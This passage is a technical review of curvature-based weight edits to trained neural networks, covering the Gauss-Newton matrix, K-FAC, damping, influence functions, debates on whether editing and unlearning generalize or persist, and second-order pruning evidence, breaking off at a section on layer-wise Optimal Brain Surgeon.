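# Do Second-Order Weight Edits to Trained Neural Networks Produce Behavior Changes That Generalize?

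## What a second-order edit is and what it would mean for it to generalize

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A stack of layers turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by multiplying it by the weights and transforming the result. For a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next word. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the outputs match a collection of examples.

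People often want to change one thing about a network after training has finished. For example, a language model may name a former office-holder as the current one, or recite somebody's phone number. Retraining from scratch on corrected data is the cleanest remedy, but it takes the most compute. The usual alternative is fine-tuning, which takes less compute and continues the training briefly on a small set of new examples. Fine-tuning can produce the new behavior on those examples, but it also changes weights that other behaviors depend on, so it can damage the network's behavior on topics far from the edit.

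A second-order edit uses an estimate of the loss's curvature to find a weight change that has the intended effect and disturbs the network's other behavior as little as possible. Curvature is how sharply the loss bends as the weights move. "Second-order" refers to second derivatives, which measure curvature, whereas ordinary training uses only first derivatives, which measure slope. Researchers developed much of the mathematics to make training faster, and editing methods reuse it.

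### The loss near a trained network

Let θ be the list of all the network's weights. The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one per weight, each giving how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. These slopes change as the weights change, and the Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives that records how fast, with one entry for every pair of weights.

An edit involves two sets of examples. The target set holds the examples whose behavior is to change, and the retain set holds examples on which behavior should stay the same. Let L be the loss on the retain set and δ a change to the weights. For small δ,

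L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L·δ + ½δᵀHδ.

Here ∇L is the gradient of L. If training has brought the retained loss to a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and so is the middle term. Under the resulting quadratic approximation, the change δ increases the retained loss by ½δᵀHδ.

A low-curvature direction is one in which the loss hardly rises as the weights move, like the floor of a long valley with steep sides. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026), a method for editing language models, builds on earlier findings that the loss of a trained network, as described by its Hessian, curves sharply in a small number of directions and is flat in the others. If that is right, the weights can change in many ways with little effect on the loss, and the problem is to find a change among these that also makes the intended edit.

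### The basic edit

The edit starts from a score that should go up on the target set. To correct a fact, the score could be the log-probability of the new answer. To stop the model from producing an output, it could be the loss on that output, since a higher loss means the output is less likely. Let g be the gradient of this score. To first order, a weight change δ raises the score by g·δ. The edit is the δ that maximizes g·δ while keeping ½δᵀHδ below some limit c.

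The method of Lagrange multipliers solves it in two lines. At the best δ, the gradient of the objective must be a multiple of the gradient of the constraint, so g = μHδ for some positive number μ. Multiplying both sides by the inverse of H gives

δ = (1/μ) H⁻¹g.

So the edit is proportional to H⁻¹g, and the limit c only sets its length. When H is diagonal, the formula divides each slope by the curvature in the same direction, so the edit moves the weights less in directions that matter a lot to the retain set and more in flat directions. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same derivation for unlearning, changing a trained model so that it no longer produces, or no longer reflects, a chosen set of data.

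An example with two weights shows the effect. Let H = diag(100, 1), so the retained loss curves 100 times more sharply along the first weight than along the second. Let g = (1, 1), so equal changes to either weight have the same effect on the target. Suppose the edit must produce one unit of that effect.

A plain gradient step moves both weights by the same amount, δ = (0.5, 0.5), and its predicted damage is ½(100 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25), or about 12.6. The curvature-scaled step rescales H⁻¹g = (0.01, 1) to one unit of effect, which gives δ = (0.0099, 0.990) and a predicted damage of 0.495. That is about 25 times less damage than the plain step for the same target effect.

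An edit with a target effect of size t raises the loss by t²/(2gᵀH⁻¹g). Doubling the target effect therefore quadruples the increase in loss, even where the quadratic approximation is exact.

### Why the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian

Nobody can use this formula as it stands on a large network. The first obstacle is that the Hessian of a neural network's loss can have negative curvature in some directions, as *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (Martens, 2014) points out. A quadratic model then predicts that the loss will fall without limit as the weights move in those directions. For an edit, the constraint would then favor an enormous step instead of preventing one.

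The standard repair treats the network, which turns weights into outputs, separately from the loss function, which turns outputs into a number. The Gauss-Newton matrix, G, is the Hessian obtained by replacing the network with its linear approximation in the weights and keeping the loss function exact. It equals the average over examples of JᵀH_L J, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights and H_L is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. The usual loss functions are convex in the outputs, so G has no negative curvature. Martens adds that contributions from different examples cannot cancel one another in G, which should make it easier to estimate from a sample.

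The exact Hessian contains one more term, in which the slope of the loss at each output multiplies the curvature of that output. This term vanishes if the network predicts every example almost perfectly, which a language model cannot do because the next word in a text is seldom certain. In networks built from piecewise-linear units, the two matrices agree within each layer, but the terms that link one layer to another can differ. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) shows this and gives a two-weight counterexample to Martens's claim that the matrices coincide for such networks wherever the Hessian exists.

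G has a second interpretation that is more useful for editing. The Fisher matrix, F, measures how much a network's output probabilities change when its weights change. The KL divergence (a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are) between the old outputs and the new ones is approximately ½δᵀFδ. Martens shows that F and G are the same matrix for the two most common losses, which are squared error and cross-entropy applied to a classifier's or language model's probabilities. Replacing H with G therefore makes the constraint limit how much the outputs on the retain set may change, whatever their loss.

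This matters because large language models generally stop training before they reach a minimum, so the slope of the loss is not zero, although the first derivation assumes it is. The distance between the original and edited models' outputs is always at its minimum when the weights are unchanged, whether or not training converged, so the quadratic form is valid at any weights. Ikram and colleagues derive the same matrix from the Bregman divergence, which measures the change in loss minus its linear part. But if the retained loss still has a slope at the starting weights, an edit can raise or lower that loss through the linear part while the Bregman divergence stays small.

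### How K-FAC makes the matrix small enough

The second obstacle is the size of the matrix. A single layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has nearly 17 million weights, so its block of the Gauss-Newton matrix would have about 281 trillion entries. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, the compression that most of the newer editing work relies on. The version that editing methods use makes two simplifications.

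The first is to ignore all interaction between layers, which leaves one curvature block per layer. The second is to average the inputs and the output gradients separately within each block. On a given example, the gradient for the weight that connects input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the value arriving at that input and sⱼ is the gradient at that output. Each entry of the block is the average of the product of two such gradients, aᵢsⱼ and aₖsₗ. K-FAC replaces this with the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of sⱼsₗ.

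The whole block is then the Kronecker product of two small matrices, A for the inputs and S for the output gradients. For the layer above, they hold about 34 million numbers in total. Inverting the block also takes much less computation. If Q is the target gradient arranged as a matrix in the layer's shape, the edit for that layer is proportional to S⁻¹QA⁻¹. A and S also stay the same size however many examples are used to estimate them, so the estimate can use an entire retain set, whereas many other methods check a small batch at a time.

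*Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues, 2025) shows that K-FAC is exact for linear regression, where the Gauss-Newton matrix is already a Kronecker product of the input statistics and an identity matrix. In a deep network, the inputs to a layer and the gradients at its outputs vary together, and K-FAC ignores this dependence. Martens and Grosse call this a major approximation that is unlikely to become exact under any realistic assumptions, but they found that it captured the coarse structure of the true matrix in a small network trained on handwritten digits.

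George, Laurent and colleagues (2018), in *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis*, proposed a correction to K-FAC called EK-FAC. Every curvature matrix has a set of perpendicular directions, the eigenvectors, and a curvature along each, the eigenvalue. K-FAC estimates both. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but replaces each eigenvalue with the average squared size of individual examples' gradients along that direction. George and colleagues proved that the result is always at least as close to the true matrix as K-FAC's estimate, measured by the sum of squared errors over all entries. They also warned that a closer matrix need not give a better step, since the step uses the matrix's inverse.

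Hong and colleagues measured where the error comes from in networks small enough for them to compute the exact Hessian. They trained the networks on 8-by-8 images of digits, applied each approximate inverse to a vector and then the true Hessian to the result, and checked how close the output was to the original vector. In an eight-layer network, replacing the Hessian with Gauss-Newton accounted for 3.5 percent of the total error after 10 passes through the data and 0.04 percent after 1,000. Ignoring the links between layers added roughly 7 to 13 percent. The rest came from the Kronecker compression, and at the two earlier checkpoints most of that came from wrong eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. The proportions may not hold for language models, which are much larger and have attention layers.

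The true Fisher matrix averages over outputs drawn from the model's own predictions. A shortcut called the "empirical Fisher", often also just called the Fisher, uses the labels in the data instead. It takes less computation but can get the scale badly wrong. Martens gives an example with one weight θ and loss ½θ², where the true curvature is 1 everywhere and the empirical Fisher is θ². At θ = 0.1, the right step has length 0.1, but dividing the slope by the empirical Fisher gives a step of length 10.

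### Damping

Dividing by curvature can make an edit too large to trust when the curvature is close to zero. Suppose the earlier example had a third weight, with curvature 0.0001 and slope 0.01. This weight has little effect on the target per unit of change, but the formula assigns it 0.01/0.0001 = 100, compared with 1 for the second weight. Scaled to one unit of target effect, the edit moves the third weight by almost 50 and the second by about 0.5. The predicted increase in loss falls to 0.249, which looks like an improvement, but there is little reason to expect a curve fitted at one point to be accurate 50 units away.

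Damping adds a small constant λ to every diagonal entry of the curvature matrix before inversion, so the edit becomes proportional to (G + λI)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. With λ = 0.01, the third weight moves by 0.98 instead of 50, and the predicted cost is 0.485. McKinney and colleagues note that damping is equivalent to penalizing how far the weights move. Martens and Grosse report that powerful second-order methods usually fail completely without it.

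Making λ too large also spoils the edit. In the two-weight example, λ = 100 raises the damage from 0.495 to 5.85, and as λ grows further the step approaches the plain gradient step, where the damage is 12.6. A large λ swamps the small eigenvalues, which distinguish the safe directions from the rest.

The choice of λ varies widely. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, set λ separately for each layer, at a tenth of that layer's average eigenvalue. McKinney and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ for one set of experiments and 10⁻¹⁴ for another. These raw values are hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the eigenvalues they are added to, but the choice matters because it determines how far an edit can move the weights in directions that the data barely constrain.

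### One computed step, or many constrained ones

The formula describes a single step, and some methods apply it only once. McKinney and colleagues computed one step for Llama-2-7b, a language model with about 7 billion weights, on a benchmark of questions about invented authors. To suppress hazardous knowledge in another model of that size, they took eight steps, four for biology and then four for cybersecurity. They re-estimated the curvature for each step and scaled the step so that it would change the outputs by roughly the same amount each time.

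CrispEdit (Ikram et al.) instead fine-tunes on the new facts while keeping the weights from moving in the steepest directions. It estimates the curvature once, from samples of Wikipedia text, ranks the directions from steep to flat, and excludes the steepest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature. At every fine-tuning step, it removes the gradient's components in the excluded directions. In the two-weight example, a share of 90 percent excludes the first weight, so the edit becomes (0, 1). This raises the original loss by 0.5, only slightly more than the optimal edit's 0.495.

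The term "second-order edit" covers both single jumps and projected fine-tuning. A single jump relies on the target score continuing to rise in a straight line. Projected fine-tuning can follow a curve because it computes a new gradient at each step, but it may move the weights far from the point where the curvature estimate was accurate. In an experiment on a small image classifier, Ikram and colleagues dealt with this by recomputing the projection whenever the weights had drifted by more than 25 percent.

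### What the derivation takes for granted

The step has to be small because both approximations, linear for the target and quadratic for the retain set, are guaranteed to be accurate only near the starting weights. Martens warns that a quadratic model can start out accurate but severely underestimate the curvature further along the step. How small the step must be depends on the network, and setting a weight to zero, as pruning does, may already be too large a change.

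The weights should lie near a minimum of the retained loss, at least if the edit is meant to protect that loss itself. The Gauss-Newton version relaxes this requirement, as described above, but it applies in full when the formula is used to estimate what training would have produced without some example. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, a survey of that use, list unfinished training, damping and linearization as separate sources of error. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, add that the computed step describes a local neighborhood of the current weights. It is closer to resuming training from those weights than to training a new network.

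The curvature estimate has to be accurate, but every approximation described so far (the linearized network, the separate layers, the factored blocks, the damping) makes it less accurate. Errors matter most in directions where the estimate is too low, because the edit moves the weights furthest there.

Finally, the retain set has to cover the capabilities the edit should preserve. If some weights are active only on French text and the retain set is entirely in English, their measured curvature is zero, and the formula treats them as free to move. A better matrix would not help, because the data contains no information about French. Ikram and colleagues describe their retain set as a proxy for the capabilities they want to preserve. For the biology edit, McKinney and colleagues used 4,000 passages from Wikipedia, about two million tokens (words or pieces of words). That is much more text than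 a small batch, but still very little compared with the range of things a language model can do.

### Three tests

Suppose a town's library now opens at nine instead of ten, and an engineer edits the town's chatbot with one question, "When does the library open?", and the answer "nine". The chatbot then gives the new answer to that question. Researchers call this reliability or efficacy, and it shows only that the optimization worked.

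An edit generalizes if it produces the new behavior on inputs that call for that behavior but were not used to compute the edit. To pass this test, the chatbot must tell someone who wants to return a book at half past nine that the library will be open, not just answer "nine" to the original question. Ikram and colleagues measure generalization with paraphrases of the edited questions, a fairly mild test. The book return is harder because the chatbot has to infer the answer from the new fact.

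Specificity is how little behavior outside the target changes. The chatbot's edit fails on specificity if the chatbot also starts saying that the swimming pool opens at nine. Two kinds of measurement are common, and they can disagree. Ikram and colleagues compare scores on general benchmarks before and after the edit. McKinney and colleagues also measure the KL divergence between the old and new outputs on thousands of unrelated instructions, which can detect changes that don't affect a multiple-choice score.

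Persistence is the degree to which the edit survives later training. Suppose that a month later the town fine-tunes the chatbot on new parking rules. If the chatbot's answer is again that the library opens at ten, the edit has not persisted, although nobody meant to reverse it. A result on persistence means little without a description of the later training, since text about parking may affect the edit very differently from text about libraries.

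Some edits can also be compared with a retraining baseline, which is a model trained again with the data changed. The edited model should behave like the retrained one. This comparison suits cases where the unwanted behavior comes from known training examples, but it is less useful when nobody knows which training documents produced the behavior.

Of these tests, the derivation directly addresses only specificity, through a term that covers just the retain set. It doesn't account for later training, and it addresses generalization only indirectly. If a new input has target gradient g′, the edit changes its score by about g′·δ, which is proportional to g′ᵀH⁻¹g. The edit therefore carries over to the extent that the new input's score and the edited input's score depend on the same weights, with low-curvature directions counting more than high-curvature ones.

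In the two-weight example, one rephrasing of the edited question might depend only on the second weight, g′ = (0, 1), and another only on the first, g′ = (1, 0). The curvature-scaled edit gives the first rephrasing 0.99 units of the new behavior and the second 0.0099. A plain gradient step would have given each of them 0.5, but with more harm to the retain set. Protecting the steep directions can thus reduce that harm and also make the edit narrower. Whether it does so in a real network depends on whether the shared machinery for a behavior lies in the flat or the steep directions, which we cannot determine from algebra alone.

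## Three views of what these edits achieve

Researchers who agree on the formula for a second-order edit can still disagree about what it does to a real network. The people who build these edits are the most optimistic. They think a local change to the weights can alter the targeted behavior and preserve the rest, given a good curvature estimate and a broad retain set. Some critics argue that a local step cannot replace retraining. Others argue that edits change a model's outputs but leave the underlying knowledge in place. The critics mostly studied related methods, so applying their arguments to second-order edits takes some inference.

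### Curvature can protect the whole retain set at once

The optimistic case starts from weaknesses in ordinary training-based methods. Many unlearning methods use a single loss to make the target outputs less likely while keeping outputs on the retain set close to the originals. McKinney and colleagues point out that each training step can check only a small sample of retained examples, so it may damage behavior the sample doesn't cover. The balance between the two goals also needs careful tuning. Ikram and colleagues add that the retain set is usually far larger than the set of edits, so training on both takes a lot of compute.

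A curvature matrix summarizes the whole retain set before the edit begins, so later steps can use this summary instead of running the passages through the network again. Ikram and colleagues also reuse one summary for many edits.

The summary has to capture how weights interact. Some earlier second-order unlearning methods kept only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, which treats each weight separately. Suppose the output on every retained input depends on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂, while the target score depends only on w₁. Raising w₁ by one and lowering w₂ by one changes the target score and leaves the retained outputs unchanged. The diagonal omits the interaction between the two weights, so a diagonal edit moves only w₁ and changes every retained output. McKinney and colleagues prefer K-FAC for this reason.

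Ikram and colleagues also argue that some earlier editing methods impose the wrong constraint. AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, looks for weight changes that leave a layer's response to retained inputs the same. Such changes cannot affect the final outputs for those inputs, so a curvature constraint allows them too. It also allows changes to the layer's response that don't affect those outputs. Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, the directions AlphaEdit permits are a subset of those with zero curvature. They expect the additional directions to allow a better trade-off between making the edit and preserving other abilities. The proof doesn't show which method works better, because in practice both also allow directions where the relevant quantity is small but not zero.

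The argument that these edits generalize is less developed. Ikram and colleagues suggest that protecting other abilities can help the edit itself, since a model must still write fluently and follow instructions to state a new fact in its own words. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) offers some support from a different task. Its K-FAC-based edit for suppressing memorized text generalized to unseen memorized passages better than a leading earlier method.

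McKinney and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they say that the error from treating a neural network as linear is typically unknown. They also accept that further training can undo their edit, so they propose saving the difference between the edited and original weights and adding it again after the training. This could help a company that fine-tunes models for customers on its own servers, but it cannot protect a model whose weights anyone can download.

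### A local step cannot stand in for retraining

The doubts about retraining come from work on influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted for more or less. Suppose the weights θ* minimize the average training loss, and add a small multiple ε of one example's loss, ℓ. At the new minimum, θ* + δ, the total gradient must again be zero. To first order, this means Hδ + ε∇ℓ = 0, so

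δ = −εH⁻¹∇ℓ.

Removing one of n examples corresponds to ε = −1/n, which gives δ = (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ. This has the same form as the basic edit with g = ∇ℓ, except that H now covers all the training data. The step that makes an example less likely with the smallest estimated increase in training loss is therefore also an estimate of how the weights would have differed if the model had been trained without that example.

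The derivation assumes a single minimum that shifts smoothly as ε changes. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, argue that deep networks often violate this assumption. Deep networks have non-convex losses, so training from different starting points can produce very different weights with similar losses. For example, a network with one weight θ, output θ² and loss (θ² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1. At θ = 1, the formula describes only the loss around that minimum, but retraining from another random start may end near −1.

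Even from a fixed starting point, Basu and colleagues expect the approximation to get worse with depth. They suggest that the very large curvature of deep networks leads to large errors in the local expansion. But a quadratic approximation already accounts for curvature, so it would be wrong only if the curvature also changed along the step. Their evidence for the link between curvature and error is an observed association, not a proof. They found influence estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks.

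Some of the mismatch between an edit and a retrained model may also come from noise in the retraining. If training stopped early, more training on the same data will change the model's behavior, and can change it more than removing one example does. Basu and colleagues therefore question whether retraining without a single example is a reliable standard for very large datasets, and they suggest removing groups of examples instead.

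Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, make a related argument about tracing a language model's outputs to its training data. They argue that when most directions have almost no curvature, adding a damping term λ makes the inverse matrix close to I/λ, so the curvature correction does little and the formula reduces to comparing gradients. This is right for directions whose curvature is far below λ, but not for the steep ones. With λ = 0.01, a direction of curvature 100 is scaled by about 0.01, while a flat direction is scaled by 100. Defenders of second-order edits want curvature for this reason, because it keeps the edit out of the few steep directions.

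Li and colleagues think a more fundamental problem is that changes in weights need not correspond to changes in behavior. In the example above, moving θ from 1 to −1 leaves the output the same. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless and on harmful examples moved a model's weights by similar distances but had very different effects on its safety. This objection is weaker against edits than against measures based on weight distance, because designers choose and test edits by their effect on outputs. But it does suggest that researchers should compare edited and retrained models by their outputs, not their weights.

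Some defenders of the formula accept that it does not predict retraining. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* acknowledges earlier findings of inaccuracy and adopts a different goal from *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, the proximal Bregman response function. It gives the weights that minimize

D(θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² + εℓ(θ),

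where θ₀ is the current weights and D is the average Bregman divergence between the new and current outputs. The first two terms penalize changes in outputs and weights, and a negative ε raises the example's loss. Near θ₀, the solution is δ = −ε(G + λI)⁻¹∇ℓ, the damped Gauss-Newton step. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the step as the exact influence for this objective, not an approximation to retraining. "Exact" applies only to an infinitesimal ε, so an edit large enough to matter still has an approximation error, and K-FAC adds more.

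The reply defends the formula but gives up the claim that most interests people who want their data removed. The camps also overlap, because Juhan Bae and Roger Grosse co-wrote both the paper that proposed this goal and the one by McKinney and colleagues, which uses similar steps to approximate retraining.

### Small changes favor shortcuts

An edit could also fail even when the mathematics works perfectly. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares editing with adversarial attacks, which make tiny changes to an input, such as an image, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Attackers and editors both seek a chosen output with the least effort. Attacks succeed because networks contain shortcuts, which are routes from input to output that have little to do with meaning. Liu and colleagues see nothing in current editing methods that prevents edits from using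 these shortcuts.

Their criticism concerns "locate-then-edit" methods, including AlphaEdit. These methods find the word and layer with the most control over the answer, then change the layer's weights so that the word's representation leads to the new answer. For the town's chatbot, the word might be "library". The edit could succeed by linking "library" to "nine", with little influence from the words in between. The chatbot might then also complete "The library does not open at" with "nine".

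Liu and colleagues argue that the editing objective specifies when to give the new answer but not when to withhold it. They conclude that precise editing conflicts with fully understanding the fact. Standard tests can miss this because they always count the new answer as correct, so Liu and colleagues add negated prompts and true-or-false questions. They note, however, that passing these would not prove that the model had learned what the fact means.

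A second-order edit need not single out one word, and it minimizes disturbance to the retain set rather than effort in general, but part of the worry still applies. A link from "library" to "nine" barely disturbs a retain set that never mentions the library's hours, so the curvature constraint does not rule it out. Ikram and colleagues also warn that edits can score well on the measure of success without succeeding. They mainly worry about hidden damage to reasoning and fluency, whereas Liu and colleagues question whether the model has learned the edited fact at all.

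Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, make a similar argument about removal. They distinguish suppressing information, so that the model no longer outputs it, from erasing it. Suppose unlearning adds changes E₁ and E₂ to the weights W₁ and W₂ of a two-layer linear network. The new output is

(W₂ + E₂)(W₁ + E₁)x = W₂W₁x + E₂W₁x + W₂E₁x + E₂E₁x.

When the changes are small, the last term is negligible. Xu and colleagues reason that small or local changes can disrupt the output while leaving the internal representations mostly intact, so brief training can restore the lost behavior. Larger changes across many layers interact and can cause lasting damage. They present this as an intuition and do not prove that it holds for every method.

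Xu and colleagues call forgetting reversible if brief training almost restores performance on the forgotten material, and catastrophic if other abilities collapse too. They found the ideal, irreversible forgetting that leaves other abilities intact, exceptionally hard to achieve, although one method seemed to manage it under restricted conditions. They conclude that durable erasure requires substantial changes to representations, which is a problem for any method designed to change the model as little as possible.

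The conflict may be avoidable. A second-order edit limits changes on the retain set but could still transform the representations of target inputs. Xu and colleagues mainly tested methods that use only first derivatives. The later training material also matters, because a model that recovers hazardous biology after training on hazardous biology may have relearned it. Recovery after training on unrelated text is better evidence that the edit never removed the information.

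### Where the predictions differ

The three views disagree on six questions. Where the authors did not address a question directly, the table gives the answer their argument implies and marks it as implied.

| Question | Curvature allows precise edits (McKinney and colleagues; Ikram and colleagues) | A local step is not retraining (Basu and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Edits use shortcuts or suppress outputs (Liu and colleagues; Xu and colleagues) |
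|---|---|---|---|
| Does the approximation hold at the size of a useful edit? | Yes, if steps are small and the curvature estimate is good | Often not in deep networks | Even an accurate step can use a shortcut (implied) |
| Does the edited model match a retrained one? | Its outputs can come close, without a guarantee | Poorly in deep networks, and retraining itself is noisy | Similar outputs can hide knowledge that remains |
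| Does the edit carry over to new inputs? | Yes, at least to rephrased questions | Unevenly, since accuracy varies between test inputs (implied) | Not to negations or true-or-false questions |
| Are side effects small? | Yes, with good curvature and a broad retain set | Predictions of damage are unreliable in deep networks (implied) | The new answer appears where it is wrong, and strong unlearning can damage other abilities |
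| Does the edit remove the behavior? | It makes the unwanted outputs unlikely | A computed removal may not reproduce the effect of leaving the data out (implied) | It usually suppresses the behavior without erasing it |
| Does the edit survive later training? | Not reliably, but the model's owner can apply it again | No clear prediction | Usually not, unless representations changed substantially |

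Several results would fit more than one view. If an edited model differs from a retrained one but answers new questions correctly and keeps its other abilities, Basu and colleagues could be right about retraining and Ikram and colleagues about editing. If an edit disturbs the retain set exactly as much as the formula predicts but fails on negated questions, the curvature estimate did not cause the failure.

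## Does the quadratic approximation hold when weights really change? Evidence from pruning

Pruning shrinks a trained network by setting some of its weights to zero. A zero weight needs no multiplication and little storage, so a pruned network can run on cheaper hardware. Researchers have used curvature to choose which weights to delete since 1989, long before anyone used it to correct facts in a language model. A typical pruning experiment deletes half the weights or more. Such a large change is a good test of the claim behind every second-order edit, that ½δᵀHδ predicts the damage a weight change will do.

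### The cost of deleting one weight

Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, estimated how much the loss would rise if they deleted each weight, then deleted the weights with the lowest estimates. Deleting weight q changes it by −w_q. They assumed that training had reached a minimum, that the loss was quadratic and that the weights did not interact, so only the diagonal of the Hessian mattered. The predicted cost is then

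½H_qq w_q².

Deleting a large weight can raise the loss less than deleting a small one if the loss is flatter in the large weight's direction. Magnitude pruning, the most common alternative to second-order pruning, deletes the smallest weights, which amounts to assuming that the curvature is the same for every weight.

Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, dropped the assumption that weights do not interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, deletes one weight and adjusts all the others to compensate. It minimizes ½δᵀHδ on the condition that the q-th entry of δ equals −w_q. Let e_q be the vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives Hδ = −λe_q, where λ is now the multiplier, so δ = −λH⁻¹e_q. The condition on the q-th entry then requires λ = w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq. The full weight change and its cost are

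δ = −(w_q/[H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q and w_q²/(2[H⁻¹]_qq).

This is the basic second-order edit with an unusual target. For a positive weight, the score to raise is −w_q, its gradient is g = −e_q, and it must rise by t = w_q. Substituting these into the earlier formula for the increase in loss from an edit, t²/(2gᵀH⁻¹g), gives the same answer.

Take two weights with

H = [[2, 1], [1, 2]],

and delete the first, which equals 1. The diagonal estimate of the cost is ½ × 2 × 1² = 1.0. The inverse of H is ⅓[[2, −1], [−1, 2]], so [H⁻¹]₁₁ = ⅔ and the compensated cost is 1/(2 × ⅔) = 0.75. The weight change is δ = (−1, 0.5). The first weight falls to zero, and the second rises by 0.5 to take over part of its work.

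Hassibi and Stork found large interactions between weights in every problem they tried. In one, a nine-weight network computed exclusive-or, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Starting from one trained solution, magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight that the network needed, and retraining could not fix the error. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the rest, and the resulting network made no errors. On three benchmark problems based on logical rules, it cut networks of 58, 39 and 39 weights to 14, 15 and 4 with the same accuracy and no retraining. These networks are tiny, but the results show that adjusting the remaining weights can exactly preserve behavior when a network has more weights than it needs.

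### Where the prediction starts to fail

Le Cun and colleagues compared predicted with actual loss on a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable weights. They deleted weights in order of the predicted increase in loss, smallest first, and added up the predicted increases. The total agreed well with the actual increase until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30 percent. After that, the actual loss rose faster than predicted.

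They gave two reasons. Interactions between weights, which the diagonal formula ignores, matter more as deletions accumulate. Later deletions also remove larger weights, which moves the network too far for the quadratic approximation to hold.

The two-weight example shows the first problem on its own. If both weights equal 1, the diagonal formula predicts that deleting each one raises the loss by 1.0, or 2.0 in total. Deleting both actually raises the loss by ½(2 + 2 + 2) = 3.0, because the interaction between the weights adds another 1.0. The loss in this example is exactly quadratic, so the error comes entirely from the matrix entries that the diagonal formula leaves out. A wrong prediction therefore does not always mean that the quadratic approximation has failed.

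### Better curvature for larger networks

Singh and Alistarh (2020), in *WoodFisher*, kept the interactions between weights in much larger image classifiers. They used the empirical Fisher, which is built from the gradients of individual examples. Their method starts with a small multiple of the identity matrix, which acts as damping, and adds one example's gradient v at a time. A standard identity updates the inverse directly:

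F⁻¹ becomes F⁻¹ − (F⁻¹v vᵀF⁻¹)/(N + vᵀF⁻¹v),

where N is the number of examples. The method therefore never has to invert a large matrix, and Singh and Alistarh found that a few hundred gradients were usually enough. Hassibi and Stork had used the same recursion on small networks. For big networks, Singh and Alistarh kept only the interactions within blocks of weights.

The empirical Fisher's errors of scale matter less in pruning than in other uses. If every entry of H is ten times too large, every predicted increase in loss is ten times too large, and the ranking of the weights stays the same. The compensating changes to the remaining weights also stay the same, because the factor cancels. Singh and Alistarh compared the empirical Fisher with the Hessian in small networks and found that they differed mainly in scale. Good pruning results with the empirical Fisher are therefore evidence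 that its directions are right, but not that it correctly predicts how much the loss will increase.

Singh and Alistarh also compared predicted and actual loss in ResNet-20, an image classifier with about 300,000 weights. They moved the weights of one layer along the direction that would prune half of them. In each of the three layers they tried, the predicted loss stayed close to the actual loss along the whole path. This is good evidence that depth alone doesn't make the approximation fail. But each test changed only one layer, and they note that the choice of damping affects how conservative the prediction is.

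The fuller Fisher matrix helped when the whole of ResNet-20 was pruned in one step without retraining. WoodFisher's accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than that of the best magnitude-based rule with 70 percent of weights removed, and about 10 points higher with 80 percent removed. A diagonal version of the Fisher did worse than magnitude pruning beyond 30 percent. WoodFisher also beat K-FAC on a small network for handwritten digits.

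*The Optimal BERT Surgeon* (Kurtic, Campos and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to BERT, a language model with about 110 million weights. The method deletes a group of weights Q together and estimates the resulting increase in loss as ½w_Qᵀ([H⁻¹]_QQ)⁻¹w_Q, which accounts for interactions inside the group. For the two-weight example this gives 3.0, the correct increase from deleting both weights. Models pruned this way scored more than 2 points higher than models of the same size pruned with the best earlier method. Combining pruning with other kinds of compression made the model ten times smaller, and it lost less than 1 percent of its accuracy.

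Singh and Alistarh had found that larger blocks always worked better on ResNet-20, but Kurtic and colleagues got their best results with blocks of only 50 weights. A method that kept the interactions among all the weights pruned BERT less well, which they attribute to noise. They probably had too little data to estimate so many interactions. They used 1,024 gradients, which can give information about at most 1,024 directions. That is plenty for a block of 50 weights, but with all 110 million weights, the curvature in almost every direction comes from the damping alone. In editing too, a more complete matrix helps only if there is enough data to estimate it.

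### An exact quadratic for the wrong loss

Dong, Chen and Pan (2017), in *Learning to Prune Deep Neural Networks via Layer-wise Optimal Brain Surgeon*, avoided the large Hessian by measuring how much pruning changes a layer's own output instead of the loss of the whole network. Let the columns of X be the layer's inputs on some calibration data (the examples used to estimate curvature), W the original weights and Ŵ the pruned ones. The damage is ‖ŴX − WX‖², the sum of the squared changes in the layer's output before any nonlinear transformation. This output is linear in the weights, so the damage is exactly quadratic for a weight change of any size, and its gradient is zero at the original weights.

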